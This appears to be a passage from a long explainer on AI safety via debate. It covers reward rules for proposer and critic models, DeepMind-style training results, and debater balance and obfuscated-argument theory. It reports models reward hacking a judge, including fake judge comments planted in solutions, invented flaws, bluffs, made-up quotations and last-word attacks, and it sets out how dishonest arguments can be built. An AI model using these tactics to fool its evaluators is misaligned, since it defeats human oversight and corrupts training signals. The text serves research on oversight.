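This formula gives recall more weight, because a missed error usually matters more than a false alarm. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.7. Together they scored 86.3 when told to collaborate, 85.0 when told to agree and 56.4 when told to win. Across six pairings, the competitive debates scored 2 to 57 points below the pair's better model working alone. Their transcripts contained a lot of invented evidence and many overconfident claims.

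The word "win" can't be the only reason the competitive version did worse. The competitive prompts also assigned opposite sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong verdict. The collaborative version checked quotations automatically and skipped the debate if both models already agreed. Skipping those debates also helped the competitive version, but it still did worse than the collaborative one.

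The choice of judge also made a large difference to the competitive score. The competitive pair scored 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 80.2 when Llama judged a debate between the same two models. The collaborative score hardly changed.

### Dividing a fixed reward

In training, a designer can oppose two roles by dividing a fixed reward between them. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a judge model reads the proposer's solution and the critic's reply and votes eight times. The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

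This is a constant-sum reward because the total is always 1. Subtracting a half from each side's reward would make it zero-sum, as in the original debate game, without changing anyone's best strategy. The rule doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a designer can use it when nobody knows the answer, but it rewards a side for convincing the judge even when the judge is wrong.

Rewarding every vote, rather than only a win, can discourage gambling. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is losing a win-or-lose game has a reason to gamble, as a Go player does by starting a large fight. Suppose a critic expects three votes out of eight for a sound but minor objection. A wild accusation would win six votes a third of the time and none otherwise. If the critic is rewarded only for winning a majority, the accusation is the better choice, because the minor objection never wins. If the reward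 is the critic's share of the votes, the objection scores 0.375 and the accusation averages 0.25.

### Why honesty might be the best strategy

The case for training on such a reward rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice lies, Bob can expose her and win, so she would do better to tell the truth. If she tells the truth, she can refute Bob's false accusations, so he gains nothing by making them. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of their game, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

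Irving and colleagues illustrate refutation with a question about prime numbers. Suppose Alice states the number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them but can add, so Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty divisions, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove a much more general result for ideal players, but they treat it only as an analogy for debates in ordinary language.

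The argument makes demands on the judge:

- The judge must be able to settle the last disputed point and must go by it, even if the conclusion is unwelcome. People tend to accept weak arguments for what they already believe.
- One successful refutation must be enough. If Bob makes a moving point and a misleading one, and Alice exposes the second, the judge should not give him the win for the first.
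- Lying must be costly. Irving and colleagues had judges vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues note that if lies really are easier to refute, this rule implies that the best debaters never lie.

The agents also need similar ability, and one of them must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, which isn't always possible. Training has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe how this could fail. Both agents could become honest and lose their skill at exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then one of them could start lying and win.

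The two sides must also remain opponents. If both were rewarded for honesty, they could collude by telling lies that fit together, because nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could apply. The theory behind Chen and colleagues' collaborative debates has a similar problem. It rewards each debater for the information its message adds about the correct answer, which a designer can't calculate without knowing that answer. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues asked for such messages in the prompt instead. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also proposed a score that isn't zero-sum, to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever, but its author later conceded that the argument for it was weak.

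Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement. If debaters can say anything without penalty, there is an equilibrium in which their statements have no connection with the truth and a rational judge ignores them. The proof assumes an ideal judge, and a debater can still help a real judge by pointing out a line the judge overlooked. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate has worked in some experiments, but their result means a designer can't count on the reward alone to produce an informative debate.

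Unlike the debaters of Irving and colleagues, a critic whose reward is 1 − r can't win by defending the same answer as its opponent. When the proposer is right, the critic is rewarded only if the judge makes a mistake.

### A penalty for failed objections

Suppose the proposer's payment code is correct. The judge rejects it 5% of the time if the critic says nothing and 20% of the time if the critic invents a flaw. Under the constant-sum rule, the critic earns an average of 0.05 for silence and 0.20 for the false objection, so training favours the false objection.

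The designer could subtract a penalty c whenever the critic objects and the judge accepts the code anyway. The false objection fails 80% of the time, so it now earns 0.20 − 0.80c. This is less than the 0.05 for silence if

c > (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.1875

Now suppose the code really does charge some customers twice. The judge rejects it 60% of the time if the critic explains the flaw and 30% of the time if the critic is silent. The valid objection earns 0.60 − 0.40c, which beats silence only if

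c < (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.75

A penalty between 0.1875 and 0.75 discourages the false objection but not the valid one. With a penalty of 1, the critic would earn 0.20 for the valid objection and 0.30 for staying silent, so it would do best to let the faulty code through.

The critic is often uncertain whether it has found a flaw, and the penalty determines how confident it should be before objecting. With these figures, a penalty of 0.3 makes objecting worthwhile if the critic estimates at least a 33% chance that the code is faulty. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to 71%. The smaller penalty suits designers who are more concerned about missed flaws than false alarms.

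Sometimes no penalty can deter false objections without also discouraging real ones. If a flaw is so subtle that explaining it raises the rejection rate only from 30% to 35%, any penalty above about 0.08 makes the critic keep quiet about it, and a smaller penalty won't deter the false objection. No penalty works either if the critic becomes very good at inventing flaws, because deterring false objections that succeed half the time takes a penalty above 0.9. The underlying problem is that the penalty depends on the judge's verdict, so a critic that deceives the judge avoids it.

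### Other ways to reward a critic

A designer who can check the critic's work has more choice.

| What earns the reward | What the designer needs | How a critic can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection by the judge | The judge's votes | Invent persuasive flaws |
| Rejection, with a penalty for failed objections | The judge's votes and a suitable penalty | Stay silent about flaws that are hard to explain |
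| A correct verdict | Answers already marked right or wrong | Always give the commoner verdict, or give bad reasons for the right one |
| A confirmed flaw | A test, person or second model that can check it | Report trivial flaws or fool the checker |
| A better answer after the criticism | Marks for the answer before and after | Plant a mistake to correct, if the critic also writes the first answer |
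| Agreement with the proposer | A fixed payment for agreeing | Agree without checking |

Designers can reward a critic either for reaching the correct verdict itself or for leading the judge to it. Kenton and colleagues tried both, and the second was much harder to learn. Both need a balanced set of training examples, because if 90% of the answers are right, a critic that approves everything gets 90% of the available reward. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that reward hacking occurred on unbalanced data and stopped when the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

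Even when the examples are balanced, a critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to grade mathematical proofs. The model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it cited didn't exist. The researchers added a check on whether each cited flaw was real and justified the score. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) tests critiques indirectly, by having a model revise the answer several times using the critique. A critique that identifies the real mistake should lead to correct revisions more often than one whose verdict was a guess.

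A test can often confirm a flaw in code. If the critic claims that two clicks cause two charges, a program can click twice and count the charges. Rewarding the critic for each confirmed flaw would encourage it to list many trivial ones, so the designer might reward only flaws serious enough to change the verdict.

For peer debate, the effect on the final answer is a more natural measure. *ReCrit* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes:

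R = w₁[wrong → right] + w₂[right → right] − w₃[right → wrong] − w₄[wrong → wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if that change occurred and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₃ are the largest, so correcting an error earns the largest reward and making a correct answer wrong brings the largest penalty. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for fixing a mistake as for leaving a correct answer alone.

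Allowing the critic to agree requires no answer key, but the critic also needs a reward for agreeing. The Honest Broker was free to agree, yet doing so earned it only the votes that the judge cast against the solution anyway. The designer could give a fixed reward for agreeing, say 0.40. In the payment example, that is more than the 0.20 for a false objection and less than the 0.60 for a valid one. But if 80% of answers are correct, a critic that agrees with everything earns 0.40 on average, while one that checks every answer and never errs earns only 0.44, a small gain for the extra work. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. Planting known errors in some answers, and giving no reward for agreeing with those, would make careless agreement less rewarding.

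## What training on opposed rewards does to debaters

A game's payoffs determine which strategies would earn the most, but a model trained on them may learn different ones. The first experiments in training debaters on opposed rewards gave each debater a fixed answer to defend. In more recent ones, one agent writes a solution and the other is rewarded for getting it rejected, so training can improve the solutions as well as the arguments.

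### Early training with assigned sides

In 2023, Anthropic described debaters trained by self-play with a judge that had learned from questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Anthropic's work did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy, and that its own experiments produced a small gain.

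The debaters were two copies of Llama-3-8B, a small model, arguing about short stories that the judge could not read. One defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. On each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, then gave its confidence in that debater's answer. Training made the debater more likely to produce the version that led to higher confidence, and it did not use the correct answer to do this.

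The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was four points more accurate when judging the trained debater. Consultants, trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent, also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much text from the story. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the text they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit the trained judge's quirks.

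Refutation contributed little to the gain. The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of double consultancies, where neither side answers the other. The judge was also as accurate in one-round debates, where neither side can reply, as in two-round debates. The opponent may have mattered mainly during training, because an unsupported claim looks weak next to a rival speech that includes a quotation.

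### One model as proposer and critic

The answers in that experiment were fixed, so it couldn't show whether opposed rewards lead a model to better answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model is rewarded according to another language model's judgment of its work. Any judge makes some systematic errors, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit them. A critic might prevent this by showing the judge what is wrong with a solution.

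The task was competition mathematics, similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model in training was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

One model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. It could reason privately before it wrote, but the judge and the other player saw only the finished text. A training step went as follows:

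1. The program took a problem and chose at random whether to train the solution or the critique.
2. If it chose the critique, the model wrote one solution, which stayed fixed, and then several separate critiques of it. If it chose the solution, the model wrote several solutions and one critique of each.
3. The judge read each exchange and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The votes set the reward under the constant-sum rule, minus any penalty for length or format.
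4. The algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make the better-rewarded versions of the chosen turn more likely.

Rewards for different critiques of the same solution differ only because of the critiques themselves and chance in the voting. Because both roles share one set of weights, every training step for one role also changes its opponent.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training. One removed the critic and rewarded the proposer with the judge's votes alone. The other replaced the judge with a program that checked each answer against the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the runs with a judge, they used the known answers only to measure progress.

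### Measuring the quality of the judge

A rising reward could mean that the proposer is getting better at maths or that it is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

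MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / 2,100, or 0.52. Now suppose the proposer learns to make its mistakes look convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 28 wrong ones. The judge's correct verdicts fall only from 80 to 71, but its MCC drops to 0.14 because it accepts almost everything. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject good work. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

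### What the critic changed

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is imprecise because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If the true upper end were 75.9%, the same gain of about two points would be roughly two-thirds of the gap. The gain is estimated from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

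After the peak, the reward kept rising without a critic while accuracy and MCC both fell. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its highest level. This difference matters more than the peak itself because finding the peak takes known answers. A designer who has none can't tell when to stop training and needs a method that doesn't deteriorate.

Some of this stability could have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't separate the effect of slower learning from that of the critic. However, slower learning would not obviously explain the higher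 peak.

The researchers also played earlier and later versions of the two roles against each other. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%, after which neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear cycling, in which each side keeps changing its strategy without getting better.

#### How the proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch, given that the eighth of nine had already been typed. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter would arrive after lunch and be typed first. It counted 128 orders instead of 704, and added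 remarks in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it found the smallest value of an expression by assuming that a bound could be reached. The critic pointed out that the bound could not be reached, and the judge rejected the answer after checking this.

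Tricks of this kind seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model rewarded for true answers did much better on the training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was far smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while a piece of mathematical knowledge helps with only some. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on any problem.

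Two remedies that did not use an opponent made the problem worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### When the reward and the prompt disagree

The Honest Broker prompt told the critic that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of its role. A second prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If it could find no error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without admitting that it had found none.

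Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, whichever prompt it had. It either pointed to steps that the proposer had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

Under the constant-sum rule, a quibble that changes one vote in eight earns the critic 0.125 more than a concession, so training reinforces quibbling even though the critic still loses the debate.

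A role prompt therefore mainly affects how an agent behaves at the start of training. The evidence comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and only one of the four runs with a critic used the second prompt. But the behaviour is what one would expect from the payoffs.

When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for its own verdicts, it learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the quibbling.

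#### Agents told to mislead

In a harder test, the proposer's prompt conflicted with its reward. The prompt told it to solve the problem privately and then hide a subtle mistake that changed the final answer. At first the proposer obeyed, though not always skilfully. One response included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started far below normal but recovered to about the usual peak, both with and without a critic. Late in training, the solutions looked like those of a proposer with an ordinary prompt.

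Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones, and paired it with a misled proposer and a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training, and the judge accepted its claims. The judge's verdicts were worse than with ordinary prompts, although the proposer's accuracy improved by about the same amount in both cases.

The likely reason is that training stops a model from following an instruction only when doing so lowers its reward. A proposer that gives wrong answers loses votes to one that gives right answers, so training can undo its dishonest prompt. A critic that makes false accusations gains votes if the judge can't tell they are false, so training can reinforce that half of its instruction.

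Kenton and colleagues call prompted dishonesty a relatively mild test. A habit of deception learned in earlier training might be harder to remove.

### How the critic came to dominate

In preliminary runs, the critic had no word limit. Its replies grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. This harms the proposer as well as the judge, because if the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, a right answer earns hardly more reward than a wrong one and the proposer has little to learn from.

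The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques, but not the proposer's solutions, to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly at all three limits, with about the same peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic wrote more aggressively, with bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

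The 150-word limit may also be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't have found it alone. The rule for deciding the winner adds to the difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Even after accepting the critic's point, the judge may still need to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking one step.

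Even so, Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default, unless the players are restricted in some way. A less restrictive remedy might be to reward objections the judge can check, such as counterexamples, over general disagreement. Elasky and colleagues recommend this based on their work with untrained critics, but neither study trained a critic this way.

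A critic with frozen weights worked no better than no critic, and the trials that allowed draws had the same result. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, but they describe these early trials only briefly.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To see whether a less capable judge would rely more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems by itself.

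Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy with a critic alone. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because a single critique was enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

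The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic relied mostly on bluffs when facing the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, accused the proposer of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. The proposer replied in kind. Yet the exchange drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics. In one case, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge correctly upheld the solution. A right of reply can therefore improve the verdicts without making either player more honest.

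All of these results come from problems with a definite answer, but debate is intended for tasks that no program can score. Kenton and colleagues give the example of writing code that is easy to maintain and doesn't merely pass its tests. On such tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only persuasive.

### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a single model to propose and criticise solutions to maths problems. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, mainly using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. With that judge, the proposer's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training without a critic and training on known answers, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

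The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then condemn it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published results come from one random seed, so the gain in accuracy is tentative, but the transcripts clearly show the critic's tactics.

A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse, because it learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Training stops being useful only when that difference disappears. For example, a judge that upholds 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones rejects most good work, but a right answer still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

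Several features of the set-ups could explain why the judge held up in one study and failed in the other:

- Length. Each turn in the Qwen experiment could run to 768 tokens, or somewhere over 500 words, while the DeepMind critic had at most 150 words.
- The judge. Llama 3.1 8B was much weaker than the model it judged. The DeepMind critic also turned to bluffing when the researchers weakened its judge and changed nothing else, which is the best evidence that the judge's ability matters.
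- Room for improvement. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning. A critic that already finds most of the real errors has little left to learn except persuasion.

The critic's advantage in speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

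*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows, in a formal model, that errors in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of learning, and that debaters with opposed aims can be worse for learning than debaters who cooperate. However, the DeepMind runs show that opposed rewards can still be better than a fallible judge alone.

### Does the critic need training at all?

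In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic could do nearly all the work. Rather than train any models, they generated many versions of each turn and selected the ones that did best with the judge, which approximates what training would reinforce but takes less compute.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a player drew n versions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and used the best. The chance of using the version ranked r, counting from the worst, is

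(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50 versions, the top one has a 2% chance of being drawn with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. A larger number of draws, n, therefore represents stronger optimization, and the researchers could set n separately for each player. The critic's best critique is the one that leaves the judge least convinced by the solution.

The experiments used 28 questions from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the most damaging critiques, rather than using unselected ones, barely changed accuracy further on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles but did harm with proofs, where letting the proposer think at greater length was more useful.

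A follow-up analysis suggests that an ordinary critic was enough because much of the benefit came from a steadier score rather than a stronger opponent. Averaging the judge's score over several critiques of the same solution improved accuracy a great deal. Picking the most damaging critique from the same number added very little, except on programs when the proposer could also reply.

This doesn't necessarily contradict DeepMind's finding that frozen critics didn't help, because the two methods apply different kinds of pressure. Selection can only choose among what the untrained model already writes, while training can turn a rare trick into a habit, as it did when nearly every solution came to include comments from an imaginary judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread from one question to another. A proposer that trains for thousands of steps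 against the same frozen critic may also learn what that critic overlooks.

The critics' instructions may also matter. The Arcadia prompts forbade the critic to concede, so it was fully adversarial from the start. DeepMind's default critic often conceded at first and had to learn opposition from its reward. A frozen critic with that prompt would have kept conceding, but Kenton and colleagues don't report which prompt their frozen critics had.

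Arcadia's finding of "no difference" is also tentative, because the experiment had too few questions to detect a small benefit. The researchers describe their findings on this point as inconclusive. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, where finding a counterexample was just within the critic's ability.

One of those questions asked how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula, which gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. A weak critique also gave 6 as the true value, so the formula appeared to match, and the judge put the chance that the solution was correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first neighbour, one move to return, and an average of three more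 to reach the second. The critic deserved to win because the formula was wrong, but a reward based on the judge's verdict would also have reinforced the critic's incorrect counterexample.

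## Keeping the two sides evenly matched

A judge's verdict is evidence about a claim only if it depends on the merits of the case. If one debater is much more persuasive than the other, it may win whichever side it argues, and the verdict will mostly reflect that difference in persuasiveness. Training can create such a gap, but the sides can also be uneven from the start because they run on different models or one has the harder job.

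### How far skill can decide a debate

Elo ratings, which Carro and colleagues used for their tournament, measure the gap between debaters. By the formula given earlier, a debater with a 200-point lead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%. The formula does not include which side is right, so the stronger debater has the same chance of winning whether it defends a truth or a falsehood. If a coin toss assigns the sides, the judge is therefore right half the time.

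In practice, having the right answer usually helps. Suppose it is worth 200 rating points to whoever defends it. The judge's accuracy then depends on the gap in skill:

| Gap in skill | Stronger debater has the right answer | Weaker debater has the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 200 points | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 points | 97% | 24% | 60% |

With a 400-point gap between the debaters, there is only a 56% chance that the stronger one is right when it wins, compared with 89% for the weaker one. A designer who can't close the gap should therefore at least measure it, and give more weight to wins by the weaker debater.

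### Exchanging sides

A debater's win rate on one side of a question doesn't separate the debater's skill from the advantage of the position. Suppose debater A beats debater B 70% of the time when A argues for a proposal and 50% of the time when A argues against it. A's average is 60%, ten points above even. The "for" side wins 70% of the time when A defends it and 50% when B does, so its average is also 60%. Skill and position therefore each add ten points. A designer who had only seen A argue for the proposal would have attributed all 20 points to A's skill.

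Designers can also swap the debaters' sides to check the verdict on a single question. If the same position wins both debates, the verdict depends on the position rather than on who argued for it. The designer should disregard the verdict if the same debater wins both.

One position may be easier to defend because it is true, or only because it matches what the judge already thought. The exchange can't show which, so researchers need questions with known answers.

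In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers from the science-fiction test of Michael and colleagues, in which the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. They built 20 debaters from four models, mostly by having a model write several versions of each argument and keep the one that seemed most persuasive. They had the debaters swap sides, averaged the win rates and calculated an Elo rating for each debater. None of this required the correct answers, which they then used to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones.

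Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When copies of one model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate when that model was rated more persuasive. With consultants, who had no opponent, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with highly persuasive debaters, compared with 60% when they had no help. Persuasive skill therefore seems much safer when both sides have it.

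Khan and colleagues found that their debaters, models from 2023 and early 2024, often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Choosing a tempting wrong answer reduced the problem, but some of the advantage of defending the right answer may still have come from the models' reluctance to argue for falsehoods. A model that argues equally hard for either side might show a smaller advantage.

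### Where imbalances come from

| Source of imbalance | How it can favour one side | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One agent knows more, reasons better or writes in a style the judge likes | Use one model for both sides, or have each agent argue both sides |
| Token budget | One agent can think for longer or write more | Set equal limits on private reasoning and on visible text |
| Tools | Only one agent can run code or search | Give both the same tools and show the judge the results |
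| Access to evidence | One agent has read a document that the other hasn't | Share the documents, or let each agent request the other's |
| Speaking order | Nobody can answer the last speaker | Have both write at once, or alternate who goes last |
| Difficulty of the assigned side | One position is easier to defend | Exchange sides and average the results |

Some of these remedies, such as word limits, need to be enforced. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, a GPT-4-Turbo judge rated the longer arguments higher. Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded the stated limit by 70 words, so the researchers asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

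Speaking last gave debaters an advantage in most of the pairings that Carro and colleagues tested. Some of the judges used by Khan and colleagues also changed their verdict when the two answers swapped positions in an otherwise identical transcript. Having the judge read each transcript with the answers in both orders cancels this position bias.

A tool available to both sides may help one more than the other. The debaters in the story experiment could mark a passage as a quotation, and a program showed the judge whether it matched the text. The judge was less accurate when the debaters could only argue and more accurate when they could only quote. The tool favoured the honest side because a wrong answer usually has fewer good quotations to support it, and a designer should want to keep that kind of imbalance.

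### What one model on both sides equalises

Irving and colleagues proposed training by self-play, which gives both debaters the same base model and therefore the same general knowledge and reasoning ability. A judge's preference for a particular model's style then can't favour either debater. Self-play doesn't remove differences in the debaters' documents, budgets, speaking order or positions.

Using the same model for both sides doesn't guarantee an even match, because a model may be better at finding faults than at writing solutions, or the reverse. DeepMind's proposer and critic shared one set of weights, but the critic still dominated until the researchers limited the length of its output.

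Two copies of a model also share its mistakes. If the model wrongly treats a library function as safe, the proposer will use it and the critic won't object, so the debate will miss the flaw even though the two sides are evenly matched. Using different base models may catch the error, but it makes the sides unequal in skill again.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Even when two debaters are identical, one can have a much harder task than the other. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob won because he could always tell which half of Alice's count was false. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates they ran between people, many about physics problems. In these debates, by contrast, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano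 called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Factoring gives a simple example. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice picks a value X and argues that the number has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could find the factors. He has to guess, and Alice splits the claim he chooses in the same way. If only one of the final claims is false, Bob will reach it by guessing through twenty splits in about one debate in a million.

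The judge can't side with Bob just because he says he is sure there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is right and another who says it is wrong. Every step the judge checks in the correct proof will be right, but so will nearly every step in the false one.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example itself would defeat a debate, since Bob could explain why factors are hard to find. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and they describe how a dishonest debater can construct such arguments. The debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then treats the subclaim as true, builds on it and repeats the process. After ten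 such choices, a debater with a wrong answer has made about five false claims and may not know which they are.

Longer debates and better models don't automatically solve this, because a better model can also write harder arguments. Two theoretical proposals change the rules of the debate instead.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The first proposal requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much work as solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either. The version for questions on which people may disagree works as follows:

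1. Alice carries out a plan one step at a time. Where a step needs human judgment, she states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. Together the numbers determine whether the plan continues with a yes or a no, in line with Alice's probability, so neither of them controls the result.
3. Bob checks each step and can stop the debate at any of them.
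4. If he stops it, people answer that one question. Alice loses if their answers are too far from her stated probability, and otherwise Bob loses.
5. If Bob never stops it, the result of the final step stands.

Suppose the task is to review published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves one study out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, and human raters then look only at that study. If about three-quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins.

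The rule prevents obfuscation because Alice can't rely on a large claim that nobody has checked. Bob follows the steps and stops at the first bad one, so he never has to search for factors or hidden errors.

The guarantee assumes that both debaters can predict human answers accurately and that those answers are a good guide to the truth. It also assumes that small changes in the answers don't affect the conclusion too much. If every answer's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K², and for a delicate argument K can be as large as the number of steps, which cancels the savings in human answers.

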